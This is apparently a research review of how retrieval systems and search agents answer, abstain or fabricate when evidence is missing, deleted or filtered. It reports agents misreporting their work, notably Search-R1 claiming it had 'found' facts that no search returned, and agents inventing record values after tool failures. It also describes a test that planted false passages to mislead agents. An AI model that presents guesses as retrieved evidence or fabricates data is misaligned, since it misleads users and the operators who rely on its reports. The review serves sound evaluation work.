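Without retrieval, thinking significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of the 13 models and raised it in none. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 45.0 to 6.7 per cent. The lost abstentions most often became premise denials, like Qwen3 32B's reply about copper horse armor. Reasoning may lead a model to conclude that an item does not exist because the item is unfamiliar. The effect on correct abstention changed when Thakur and colleagues counted premise denials as abstentions. With retrieval, the effect of thinking differed between models. Qwen3 8B's correct abstention rose from 35.0 to 63.4 per cent, while Gemma 4 31B's fell from 83.3 to 65.0.

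Larger models answered the answerable questions more accurately but were no better at recognising the unanswerable ones. With one search, the share of unanswerable questions on which models correctly abstained ranged from 13.0 per cent for Qwen3-Next 80B to 87.7 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking. Gemini attempted only 78.7 per cent of the answerable questions, but Gemma 4 31B without thinking attempted 95.7 per cent and still abstained on 83.3 per cent of the unanswerable ones.

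The test covers one game, and its prompt did not warn the models that the game might contain items newer than their knowledge. Such a warning might reduce premise denials. Without retrieval, GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8 per cent on the unanswerable questions, more than any other model family, although all of the new pages appeared after its published knowledge cut-off. It was probably guessing from how older items work, so its score is a useful estimate of how often such guesses succeed.

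### Gaps in the documents of commercial systems

A tester who supplies the documents can run a similar test on a commercial product without access to its internals. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and uploaded the same collection to three products. They found that 18 of the documents did not state the answer they had been collected for. They left these gaps in place and used the 18 questions as "knowledge-gap canaries". If a product answered one, they counted the answer as a grounding violation, meaning that the documents did not support it, even if it was true.

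Each product received every question three times, which gave 54 trials per product.

| Product | Underlying model | Canaries answered | Violation rate | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 16.7% | 6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 12 | 22.2% | 6 |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | 53 | 98.1% | 33 |

Over all 1,000 questions, the products were 97 to 98 per cent accurate when they answered, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown this difference. The gap between Gemini and the other two is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai is one question out of 18, which is not statistically significant.

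Do Rosario and colleagues work for CustomGPT.ai, which had the lowest violation rate. To limit bias, they hid the products' names from the judging models, used judges from three companies and released their logs. The prompts differed in a way that should have favoured the competitors. OpenAI's and Google's products were instructed to rely on the documents and given wording for declining, while CustomGPT.ai's platform did not pass on the instruction to decline. Gemini answered 53 of the 54 canaries even though its prompt explicitly invited it to decline.

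The products also behaved differently when a search found little. Excluding the canaries, CustomGPT.ai abstained 289 times, and its search had returned no citations in 258 of those cases. Gemini's search attached passages to nearly every request, and the model almost always answered. An empty result seems to be a clearer sign of missing information than poor matches are, but the products differ in too many ways to isolate this effect.

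### Whether a correct answer should count as a violation

Do Rosario and colleagues combine their results into a score,

Q = Pr[correct] − k Pr[wrong], with k = 4,

where an abstention earns nothing. A system whose answer has probability p of being correct can expect p − 4(1 − p) from giving it, so answering pays only when p is above 0.8. On the canaries, however, every answer costs 4 points, including a correct one.

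This rule is harsher than necessary to discourage guessing. Even if correct canary answers earned the usual point, Gemini's 33 correct and 20 wrong answers would total 33 − 80 = −47, while abstaining every time would score zero. The other two products would also lose points. But if the penalty for a wrong answer were only one point, Gemini would gain 13.

The special rule changes two of the paper's four rankings. At the strictest penalty, k = 9, CustomGPT.ai, the authors' own product, leads Gemini by 0.645 to 0.588. With credit restored for the correct canary answers, Gemini leads by about 0.698 to 0.665. At the mildest penalty, k = 1, OpenAI leads Gemini by 0.925 to 0.916, but restoring the credit puts Gemini first, by about 0.938 to 0.929. At k = 2 and k = 4, the order of the three products is the same either way.

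Whether it is fair to count correct answers as violations depends on what the documents are for. A member of the public asking a factual question benefits from Gemini's 33 correct answers, so a score that treats them like falsehoods understates the product's value to that person. A company that promises answers from its own files has more reason to object to them, because its users can't tell them from the 20 wrong ones. For an operator trying to withhold a fact, a correct answer is a more serious failure than a wrong one. The violation rate is therefore a poor measure of how truthful a product is, though it fairly measures how often the product answers without its documents.

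Two details of the test slightly weaken even that use. The paper reports checking every question against the collection, but it describes the 18 gaps in terms of each question's own document. If only that document was checked, another of the 1,000 might have helped answer some of those questions. All the questions also concerned public facts, so the test did not examine do Rosario and colleagues' expectation that a product that never declines to answer will invent answers about private files, where the model has no correct memory to draw on.

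### Instructions and related passages

Instructions clearly affect whether models answer. A context-only prompt borrowed from another benchmark made models decline many Minecraft questions that the wiki could answer. But Gemini's results show that instructing a model to rely on the documents does not reliably stop it from answering without them.

In a larger test, *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) instructed 12 open models, with between 135 million and 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. On 300 questions with insufficient passages, the models still answered between 40.0 per cent (Phi-4) and 99.3 per cent (SmolLM2-135M) of the time. Some models also declined when they should have answered. Qwen3-14B answered only 40.7 per cent of the insufficient cases but refused 27.0 per cent of the sufficient ones. The researchers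 counted answers without separating correct from incorrect ones, so the figures combine closed-book fallback with plain error.

The difference in passages probably explains much of the contrast with Fasolino's perfect abstention. Fasolino used passages on entirely different subjects, while Chen and colleagues used passages that nearly answered the question. One of their questions is when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. The complete evidence is one passage naming Bong Joon-ho as the director and another giving his birth year. Replacing the second with a passage about an award for the film leaves two passages about *Parasite* but no birth year.

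Chen and colleagues also measured how much easier it is to recognise an unrelated passage than a related one that lacks the answer. On SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about short texts, they used a program that only counted how many of the question's words appeared in the passage. It scored 0.993 at telling answerable questions from unrelated ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.573 when people had written the unanswerable questions specifically about the passage. A model that abstains when its passages are unrelated to the question may therefore still answer when they are related but lack the answer.

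The Minecraft test supports the same conclusion. Its questions begin with a short scene, such as a player riding across the plains and preparing to jump a fence, before asking about the new item. For 71.3 per cent of the unanswerable questions, the search returned at least one of the pages the researchers had used to build the scene. These pages match the question well but contain nothing about the item. Removing the scenes made all ten models tested correctly abstain more often.

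When individual records are removed from a system, the remaining records are often about the same person or product, so a test with random passages would make the system look safer than it is.

### How a model copies or recalls an answer

Researchers have also looked inside models to see how they choose between the text in the prompt and what they learned in training. Much of the copying from the prompt takes place in attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model is producing the next one. *DySCO*, a 2026 paper on long prompts, describes a group called retrieval heads, usually fewer than 5 per cent of the total. When the model is about to repeat a word, these heads focus on its earlier occurrence. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that the activity of individual heads fluctuates as the model writes its answer, so a fixed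 list of heads shows only which ones are active on average.

A model needs some way to select what to copy from a passage. In *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, Farahani and Johansson (2024) studied this in Atlas, an earlier model trained together with its search system. They asked Atlas for the capital of Sweden and varied the accompanying sentence. When the sentence stated that Milan became Sweden's capital in 1634, Atlas answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.95. When it called Milan the capital without mentioning Sweden, Atlas answered "Stockholm", though with a probability of only 0.51. When it stated that Milan became well known in Sweden, with no mention of capitals, Atlas answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.98.

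To find the parts of the model responsible, they measured how strongly it favoured the false answer over the true one:

Y = log [P(false answer | text) / P(true answer | text)].

They first ran Atlas on a text with the true answer and on a copy with a false answer substituted. They then reran it on the true text, replacing one internal state with its value from the false run. If Y rose sharply, that state helped to carry the copied answer. In a second experiment, they scrambled the representation of the subject (Sweden) or the relation (capital of) in the text, then restored the internal states piece by piece to see which ones made the model rely on the text.

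The results suggest that Atlas uses the words for the subject and the relation to judge whether the text is relevant and, if it is, copies the answer from the text. Atlas relied more on the text than on its memory when both could supply an answer. The test included only questions that Atlas could answer from memory, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain this. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) similarly finds that a model's late layers can copy a name from the prompt only if they attend to the words around it.

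Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, then tried to switch models between copying and recalling. They wrote sentences that placed a false answer either in a claim about the subject or in an unrelated remark. One claim put Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, "in the continent of Dublin", and the matching remark described Dublin's gardening season. They averaged the model's internal states for each type of sentence and took the difference:

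v = μ(unrelated) − μ(related).

Adding a multiple of v to the model's internal state h gives

h′ = h + αv,

where a positive α pushes the model towards recall and a negative α towards copying.

Copying was much easier to induce than recall. It took an α of −3 and worked at the subject, at the false answer or at the last word of the prompt. Restoring recall took an α of +30, worked only at the false answer, and made the model's output less fluent. Even so, Gemma2-2B, which had given almost no true answers when a sentence confidently asserted a false one, recovered 66 per cent of them on PopQA. The model still stored those answers, but the false sentence had kept it from giving them.

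These findings help explain why GPT-OSS 120B could transfer facts about Magma Cubes to the Sulfur Cube. If a few matching words make a passage seem relevant, a model can copy from it even though it answers a different question. The findings also fit the idea that a model answers from memory when the passage seems irrelevant. But they do not explain why Fasolino's model abstained, because Farahani and colleagues told their models never to say that they did not know, which left only copying and recall. The experiment also used models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and single invented sentences, and the effects were considerably weaker in the smallest model. How a large model comes to abstain when a passage is unhelpful remains largely unexplained.

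### Checking the passages before answering

Training a model to abstain more often has had mixed results. Joren and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a fifth of the answers. It then abstained on 37 to 39 per cent of MuSiQue questions, down from 54 per cent before any retraining. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a model trained specifically to abstain, on Minecraft questions. It abstained on 89.3 per cent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7 per cent for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6 per cent of the answerable ones.

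A separate program can instead judge the passages and decide whether the system should answer. Joren and colleagues combined a rating of whether the passages were sufficient with the model's estimate of its confidence, and the system abstained when the combined score was too low. Among the questions the system answered, the share it got right rose by up to 10 percentage points. They rejected the simpler rule of abstaining whenever the passages were insufficient, because it would discard the correct answers that models give even then.

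An operator who is trying to withhold information would want the simpler rule, since those correct answers may include the facts to be withheld. A system that accepts confidence in place of missing evidence would answer from memory when the model knew the fact well. RINSE, the scorer by Chen and colleagues, is closer to what such an operator needs because it reads only the question and the passages. Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same case, it scored the sufficient one higher 83.7 per cent of the time, compared with 78.4 per cent for a leading commercial model asked to judge sufficiency. To use RINSE as a barrier, the operator would still have to choose a minimum score, and any choice would let some unsupported answers through or block some supported ones.

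## What do search agents do when the evidence is removed or the tool refuses?

After a failed search, an agent has more options than a system that searches only once. It can reword the query, look up a related person or place, or stop searching and answer from memory. Its choice depends on its training and on what the search tool returns. When a tool openly reported finding nothing, some agents stopped answering almost entirely, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 kept answering from memory.

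### A search tool that refuses

In the fullest test, by Chandradevan and colleagues, agents could search a BM25 index of 21 million Wikipedia passages up to eight times per question. The test used the 257 Natural Questions (NQ) questions that remained after the screening and 300 from HotpotQA, which require linking facts from different articles. Each agent answered every question once with the full index and once after a filter had removed the evidence (about 30 passages per question, plus any stray copies of the answer).

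The researchers compared an ordinary tool, which returned the next-best passages, with the four refusals described earlier, which ranged from a bare code to an explanation with advice. They also tested a fifth alternative, which returned the same passages below a low-confidence warning. The tool's description contained no notice that it might refuse.

The seven agents were two Qwen3 models, four Claude models and Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search. All were instructed to write "unknown" if they could not answer, except Search-R1, which kept its own prompt. The table shows the percentage of NQ questions on which each of five agents abstained after the evidence was removed.

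| What the tool returned | Qwen3-8B | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-best passages | 15.2 | 15.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Passages with a warning | 20.6 | 17.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Bare code | 83.3 | 25.3 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Empty list | 85.6 | 25.3 | 2.3 | not tested | 0.0 |
| Code and explanation | 90.7 | 34.2 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Explanation and advice | 94.9 | 69.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.1 |

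Averaged over both sets of questions, the refusal that gave an explanation but no advice raised abstention from 24.4 to 83.7 per cent for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Haiku 4.5, and reduced their wrong answers from 64.5 to 10.5 per cent. Haiku's abstention varied most between the two sets, at 80.3 per cent of the HotpotQA questions but only 34.2 per cent of the NQ questions. For Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the same refusal raised average abstention only from 1.4 to 3.2 per cent.

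The warning had little effect, probably because the agents could still see the passages. With the ordinary tool, 65 per cent of wrong answers copied a phrase from an irrelevant passage. A refusal indicates that the search has failed and also removes the passages.

Some agents searched more after a refusal. Qwen3-8B went from 1.4 to 4.1 searches per HotpotQA question before it gave up, but only to 1.7 when the refusal message also suggested answering "unknown". Sonnet 5.5 went from 2.2 to 4.3 searches per question on NQ, and then usually answered anyway. Opus 5.5 made 2.3 searches with or without the refusal.

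### When the tool should refuse

In the main experiment, the researchers knew which questions had lost their evidence, so the tool refused every search on those questions. A tool in ordinary use has to detect failed searches itself. Chandradevan and colleagues tested a small program that tried to detect them from BM25 scores. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, it refused at least one search on only 16 per cent of the unanswerable NQ questions and 37 per cent of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions. A strict language-model judge reached 61 and 71 per cent, but it also refused searches on 28 per cent of the answerable NQ questions and about a third of the answerable HotpotQA questions.

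An operator who filters results deliberately has an easier task, since the filter can record each time it removes a passage. The researchers tested such a tool, which refused only when the deletion had changed that search's results. Qwen3-8B then abstained on 77.8 per cent of the NQ questions and 71.7 per cent of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 90.7 and 97.3 per cent when the tool refused every time. The rates were lower with the selective tool because some queries would not have found the forbidden passages anyway, so the tool returned its usual results and the agent could answer from them.

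### Refusals compared with instructions

Chandradevan and colleagues also added a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. It told the agents to answer "unknown" if the search results did not support an answer. For the two Qwen models and Haiku, this raised abstention from 24.4 to 32.3 per cent, a far smaller increase than the tool's refusal produced. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 abstained more under the instruction (17.3 per cent) than under the refusal (3.2 per cent).

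On NQ, the instruction cut Opus's correct answers from 41.6 to 22.2 per cent but its wrong answers only from 52.9 to 50.6 per cent, so nearly all the new abstentions replaced correct answers. This may be because a wrong answer copied from a passage seems to have support, while a correct answer from memory does not. The change would hurt someone who wants accurate answers but help an operator trying to withhold facts, since it almost halved the disclosures. Even so, Opus still answered more than a fifth of the questions correctly.

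The instruction did not affect every model in this way. Sonnet's correct and wrong answers on NQ fell by similar amounts, 3.9 and 5.0 points. The researchers combined the instruction with a refusal only for the Qwen models. With both, Qwen3-8B abstained on 95.3 per cent of the NQ questions and 99.7 per cent of the HotpotQA ones. It is unknown whether the combination would restrain the stronger Claude models.

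### How much accuracy survives without the evidence

The same experiment gives a rough measure of how much an agent depends on its documents. With the ordinary tool, let M be the percentage of questions that an agent answers correctly after the evidence has gone, and A the percentage that it answers correctly with the full index. The survival ratio is then

S = M / A.

For Opus 5.5 on NQ, this is 41.6 / 54.1, or 77 per cent.

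| Agent | NQ, full index (A) | NQ, evidence removed (M) | NQ ratio (S) | HotpotQA ratio (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 54.1% | 41.6% | 77% | 71% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46.7% | 35.0% | 75% | 50% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 43.6% | 14.8% | 34% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.8% | 5.8% | 16% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.5% | 4.3% | 14% | 12% |
| Search-R1 | 38.5% | 5.1% | 13% | 7% |

The ratio is calculated from two published rates; Chandradevan and colleagues do not report it. Opus kept at most 77 per cent of its original correct answers. The share may be lower, because some of the questions it answered correctly without the evidence may be ones it had failed with the full index. Memory probably also contributed to many of the answers in the full-index run, so the remaining 23 per cent does not measure everything that retrieval supplied.

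Related passages without the answer may have helped the agents too, as they sometimes did in the tests by Joren and colleagues. For Opus, though, the distraction outweighed any such help. It answered 41.6 per cent of NQ questions correctly with the passages, and 46.3 per cent when a refusal with an explanation replaced them.

Under the explained refusal, Sonnet and Opus were right from memory on 39 per cent of the questions on average and wrong on about 43 per cent. A user would have no simple way to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Abstention rates were low, but the agents did not always answer. On NQ with the ordinary tool, 29 per cent of Sonnet's runs were neither correct, wrong nor abstentions. The experiment counts runs that end without an answer separately, and these leave the user without the fact, just as an abstention does.

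### Search-R1 and its invented findings

Search-R1 almost never abstained. When refusals came with an explanation, it searched more instead, and its average rose from 2.9 to 4.6 searches on NQ and from 3.5 to 5.2 on HotpotQA. In 72 per cent of these runs that ended in a wrong answer, it wrote that it had found something no search had returned. After four refusals in a row, for example, it wrote that it had "found out" that the father of Laertes is Polonius. This is true in *Hamlet* and may well have come from its training data, but the model presented it as a search result.

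The training of the model explains why it does not abstain. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, used reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on the final answer:

r = EM(predicted answer, correct answer),

where EM, for exact match, is 1 if the two strings match and 0 if they do not. A guess with probability p of matching therefore earns p on average, while "unknown" always earns 0. Even a guess with a one per cent chance of success is a better choice than abstaining.

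The prompt did not encourage the model to abstain either. It told the model to search when it lacked knowledge and to answer when it needed no more, but did not cover failed searches. If the model produced neither a search nor an answer in the required format, the system added a line telling it to rethink. The reward also did not depend on the reasoning between searches, so the model was not penalized for misreporting what a search had returned. That probably contributed to the invented findings, although Chandradevan and colleagues did not test the cause directly.

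Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, tested how the reward affects abstention. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, the kind of model Search-R1 was made from, with the same method. Before training, it abstained on 47 per cent of the questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted. Within 100 training steps, the rate fell to between 3 and 14 per cent in three runs, even though the prompt permitted abstention throughout.

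The prompt does, however, affect how often the released Search-R1 abstains. With its original prompt, it abstained on 0.2 per cent of the deleted-evidence questions. With a prompt that permitted abstention, it abstained on 36.6 per cent, but also on 30.2 per cent of the questions when the evidence was still there. The new prompt restored abstention but did little to help the model tell when to abstain. The other models that Yang and colleagues compared had the same weakness, abstaining only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing.

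### Training agents to abstain

If the reward causes the problem, changing the reward should help. Yang and colleagues gave their model 1 point for a correct answer with the evidence retrieved, or for abstaining when the evidence was gone. Abstaining on an answerable question earned 0, and a wrong answer cost λ points. By the same reasoning as in do Rosario and colleagues' score, a model with the evidence in front of it gains from answering only if its probability p of being correct satisfies

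p > λ / (1 + λ).

With the exact-match reward, λ = 0 and there is no threshold. Yang and colleagues set λ to 0.1, which puts the threshold at only 9 per cent. Even with this mild penalty, a model whose training included cases with missing evidence abstained on 32.5 per cent of the deleted-evidence questions, compared with 1.4 per cent for the same base model trained on exact match.

The full method, EchoSpec, first showed the model examples of longer searches that followed the linked articles. One test question asked for Colin Kaepernick's childhood nickname after the researchers had hidden the passage that gave it. Search-R1 repeated nearly the same query three times and then hedged, while the model trained on exact match made up a nickname. The EchoSpec model searched for Kaepernick's name, biography and nickname, found no support and abstained. Across all the questions with deleted evidence,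 a Llama model trained this way abstained 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25.0 per cent when the evidence was intact. The difference was smaller for the Qwen version, which abstained 37.6 per cent of the time with the evidence deleted and 27.8 per cent with it intact.

Paying directly for abstention is risky, because abstaining is much easier than searching. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, found that a fixed reward of only 0.05 made an agent with no earlier search training abstain on 99.9 per cent of questions. They then made the reward depend on how often an earlier version of the agent had solved each question. If it had succeeded with probability p, the basic reward for abstaining was

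1 − p^γ,

where a smaller γ encourages the agent to keep trying. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earned about 0.13 on a question that the agent solved half the time and 0.45 on one that it solved one time in 20. Training then adjusted these amounts if the agent abstained too much or too little. For an agent that had already learned to search, accuracy fell slightly, from 55.2 to 52.9 per cent, but the share of its answers that were correct rose from 55.9 to 66.2 per cent.

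The released model did not repeat this success when Yang and colleagues tested it on questions with deleted evidence, where it never abstained. In one of their two question sets, 59.6 per cent of its runs ended with a request for a fifth search, although the limit was four. Those runs ended before the model chose between answering and abstaining, so the result is weak evidence about the reward itself. But it suggests that operators should test a trained agent again under the search limits it will actually have.

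### Searching an index without the supporting documents

The survival ratios suggest that strong models can fall back on memory when their documents are removed. *LiveBrowseComp* seems to report the opposite. Besides measuring closed-book scores, it tested agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents. The library labels which documents support each answer and which are irrelevant or only look useful. *LiveBrowseComp* removed every supporting document and let six open-weight models search the rest.

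With the evidence removed, the models scored much worse than they had with no search tool. Their mean pass@4 score, which allows four tries, fell from 26.1 per cent closed-book to 6.2 per cent. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5 to 8.0 per cent, and Kimi-K2.6 from 25.5 to 2.3. GLM 5.1 did best after the removal, but still fell from 23.3 to 9.4 per cent. An agent could in principle have ignored the useless documents and given its closed-book answer.

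To find out why this did not happen, the researchers examined the agents' searches in the same library and traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared. In every model they examined, more than half of the queries used information from the model's own reasoning rather than from a retrieved document, and the share rose above 60 per cent in later rounds. After a failed search, agents often just rephrased the query. Even when a search returned a document that supported the answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds only 25 to 32 per cent of the time.

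The researchers conclude that agents propose answers from memory, search mainly to confirm them, and lose direction when they find no confirmation. The query origins fit this account, but they are weaker evidence than they may seem, because BrowseComp's indirect clues force an agent to propose some names of its own before it can search effectively. A query that comes from the model may also contain a new guess rather than a remembered fact. The rise in later rounds is stronger evidence, because by then the agent has retrieved documents it could follow up.

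### Why the two experiments differ

Chandradevan and colleagues compare searching without the evidence to searching with it, while *LiveBrowseComp* compares searching without the evidence to not searching at all, so both sets of results could be correct. An explanation is still needed for why Opus answered 42 per cent of the NQ questions from memory while searching, whereas the six models in *LiveBrowseComp* lost about three-quarters of their closed-book score.

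Differences in the instructions are a strong candidate explanation. The closed-book prompt encouraged guessing, but the default search prompt asked for credible sources and told the models to avoid unsupported speculation. Chandradevan and colleagues found that one sentence about evidence in the prompt cut Opus's correct answers on NQ from 41.6 to 22.2 per cent. The six models in *LiveBrowseComp* may similarly have withheld answers they remembered because they could not support them.

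The published scores would hide abstentions, because pass@4 gives no credit for them and the scores do not separate them from wrong answers. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a web-search agent tested on BrowseComp-style questions openly declined to answer in 33 of its 63 failures. The scoring marked each of these abstentions as incorrect, though they are successes for an operator trying to withhold a fact.

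The questions also differ in difficulty. An NQ question usually asks for one fact, which a model either remembers or doesn't. A BrowseComp question asks for an answer that fits several clues, and a model may find the right one only occasionally. If the four attempts were independent, pass@4 scores of 26.1 and 6.2 per cent would correspond to success rates of about 7 and 2 per cent per attempt. The correct answer to such a question is often a guess, so an agent could easily abandon it after a few searches that don't support it.

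Misleading documents may have added to the loss, because the library included documents chosen for looking relevant without being helpful. Chandradevan and colleagues instead let the next-best passages take the place of the removed ones. Replacing those passages with a refusal raised Opus's correct answers by 4.7 points on NQ and 2.0 on HotpotQA, which suggests that the passages interfered only mildly. Stronger distractions can do much more damage. Yang and colleagues planted eight paraphrases of a false claim and looked at questions the agents had previously answered correctly. Agents that failed to retrieve the true source switched to the false answer on 70 to 85 per cent of these questions, compared with 25 to 34 per cent for agents that retrieved it. The planted passages stated falsehoods outright, so they are a harsher test than documents that merely fail to help.

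The two experiments have no models in common. The survival ratio on NQ ranged from 13 to 77 per cent among agents given the same questions and tool, so the average could be very different with other models. But lack of knowledge alone cannot explain the *LiveBrowseComp* result, because the same six models had answered about a quarter of the questions without searching.

It is unclear how much each of these differences contributes. Running both *LiveBrowseComp* conditions with the same instruction to guess, and counting abstentions separately, would remove the most obvious confound. Until then, the drop to 6.2 per cent is poor evidence that removing documents keeps facts from users, because the same models gave many of the answers in the closed-book run, where the prompt invited them to guess.

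### Fabrication when memory cannot help

In all these experiments, the model could already know the answer, which makes recall hard to separate from invention. Studies of tool failure avoid this problem by asking for information that exists only inside the test. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, wrote 1,024 requests for fictional records, such as a bank account's balance or a product's stock level. The model had to call a tool, which always returned an unusable result.

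They counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value the result did not support or declined for a false reason, such as an invented privacy policy. Their main analysis covers 688 of the requests. It leaves out the other 336, where the tool did not offer the requested kind of information, so a model could truthfully decline for that reason. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to base its answer on the tool's output.

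| What the tool returned | Status in the result | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired value | ok | 18.6% |
| Required field missing | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| Result cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |

When the result reported an error, none of the 172 responses was dishonest. When it reported success but contained no usable value, the rate of dishonest responses depended on what replaced the value. Redaction produced the highest rate, which matters to operators because it is a common way to withhold information. In the 45.3 per cent, Sethi and colleagues included both replies that invented a value and replies that passed on the unusable content as if it were the answer. A reply of the second kind, such as one giving an account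 balance as "[REDACTED]", is confusing but discloses nothing.

A short addition to the prompt reduced overall dishonesty from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent. It listed the kinds of result that counted as failure and required the model to write whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. Instructions to check the result without this explicit option to report failure were less effective, with dishonesty rates of 4.5 and 6.5 per cent. The judge that scored the responses belongs to the same model family as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers checked it against human labels on only 30 responses, so small differences between conditions may not be reliable.

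*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) studied longer tasks involving files, databases and a local web server. The researchers ran four agents 2,100 times with a fault planted in one of the tools. Some runs ended in a confident fabrication, which they define as a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. The rate ranged from 6 per cent for DeepSeek-V4 to 26 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

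Many of the fabricated answers came from agents treating incomplete data as complete. One agent received only half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. It added up those rows correctly, so the error is closer to overlooking missing data than to inventing a figure. Agents fabricated answers in 38.3 per cent of runs where a fault returned partial data, compared with 15.3 per cent of runs where they lacked permission to read a file.

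To check that the returned content caused this difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the tasks and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. The agents fabricated in 35.2 per cent of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8 per cent with an empty result and 16.0 per cent with an explicit denial. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in a quarter of its runs with partial data and in none with a denial. An instruction never to fabricate lowered the overall rate from 17.3 to 13.7 per cent, but did not reduce fabrication with partial data, where the agents had not detected that anything was missing.

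The denials still led to some fabrication, unlike the errors in the test by Sethi and colleagues, probably because the tasks differed. Each of Kaynar and colleagues' tasks had another route to the answer, so an agent could work around the denial and make a mistake on the way. In Sethi and colleagues' simpler test, a model that received an error had nothing else to work with.

An explicit error stopped Gemini 2.5 Flash from making up account balances, but an explicit refusal from the tool did not stop Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 from answering questions about Wikipedia subjects. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and messages differ. A plausible explanation is that the Claude models often had relevant information in memory, which they could still use after a failed search, while no model could have information about a fictional account in memory.

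## Does deleting or filtering a record stop the system from stating its content?

In the most direct test so far, deleting or filtering records stopped nearly all disclosures, though the system was small and simple. Tavakoli and Sanderson asked the system 1,000 questions about facts on certain Wikipedia pages. Its answers disclosed 17.0 per cent of the facts when the pages were available, 0.5 per cent after they were deleted and 1.0 per cent when they were filtered out at retrieval. A model that had memorised more would probably disclose more, and a model can infer a fact from the remaining documents even when none of them states it.

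### A duty not to disclose

A system often has to start withholding information when it is already in use, and what it must withhold depends on the reason. An erasure request covers information about a person, wherever it appears. A withdrawn licence usually covers one publisher's text, so the system may still state a fact from an article if another permitted source supports it. A change in access rights means the system must withhold a sentence from one user but can still show it to another. Tavakoli and Sanderson therefore define two standards. By default, they count any statement of a forbidden fact as a violation. Where the policy covers only records, an auditor can instead count a statement as a violation only if no permitted document supports it.

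Operators mostly enforce these duties by acting on records, because a program can block a record's address and an auditor can check that it did, but users receive facts rather than records. Suppose a new policy forbids disclosing the medical condition in Alice's record but allows the facts about her workplace. The system should abstain if a user asks about her health, but it should still reply that Bob is her colleague at Acme Corp if a user asks who he is. Tavakoli and Sanderson describe a system that answers the question about Bob, cites the record, and then adds that Alice has the condition. The citation is appropriate for the question about Bob, so an auditor who checked only the sources might miss the disclosure.

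A record can state several facts, each of which may also appear in other records. Removing the record withholds a fact only if no other record states it, the remaining records do not jointly imply it, and the model cannot supply it from its weights. An operator can use a text search to look for other records that state the fact, but has to test the system's answers to check the other two conditions.

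### The audit

Tavakoli and Sanderson built their test from FEVER, a collection of factual claims linked to Wikipedia pages. For each question, a BM25 search gave Llama-3-8B up to ten results. The model was set up to cite evidence where possible and to reply "INSUFFICIENT_EVIDENCE" when no permitted text supported an answer. They also used 8,268 lawful questions, leaving out any whose pages overlapped with the removed ones. They ran every question in the same form in all three states.

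| Measure | Before removal | After deletion | Under filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden fact disclosed | 17.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 95% confidence interval | 14.7–19.7% | 0.2–1.4% | 0.5–2.0% |
| Abstained | 12.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| Neither (calculated) | about 71% | about 73% | about 72% |
| Answers with a citation | 64.0% | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Lawful retrieval quality (MRR@10) | 52.3 | 52.7 | 40.4 |

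The disclosure rate is the share of the 1,000 questions for which the answer contains the forbidden fact. Abstentions count as no disclosure. Retrieval exposure is the share of questions for which the search gives the model a forbidden record. Both interventions aim to reduce exposure to zero.

The citation figure covers only answers that were not abstentions. After deletion, there were about 735 such answers, and 8 per cent of those is roughly 59. The audit measures whether the cited source supports a disclosed fact, but so few citations are a poor basis for judging the whole system. Tavakoli and Sanderson therefore also compare the disclosed fact with the passages the model received, cited or not.

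MRR, or mean reciprocal rank, measures how near the top of the results the search places a relevant page. For N questions,

MRR = (1/N) Σ 1/rank,

where rank is the position of the first relevant page. A page in first place scores 1, one in fourth place scores 0.25, and a search with no relevant page in the top ten scores 0. The table multiplies the average by 100. The loss in quality is then

1 − MRR after / MRR before,

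which comes to 22.7 per cent under filtering. After deletion, quality rose by 0.75 per cent.

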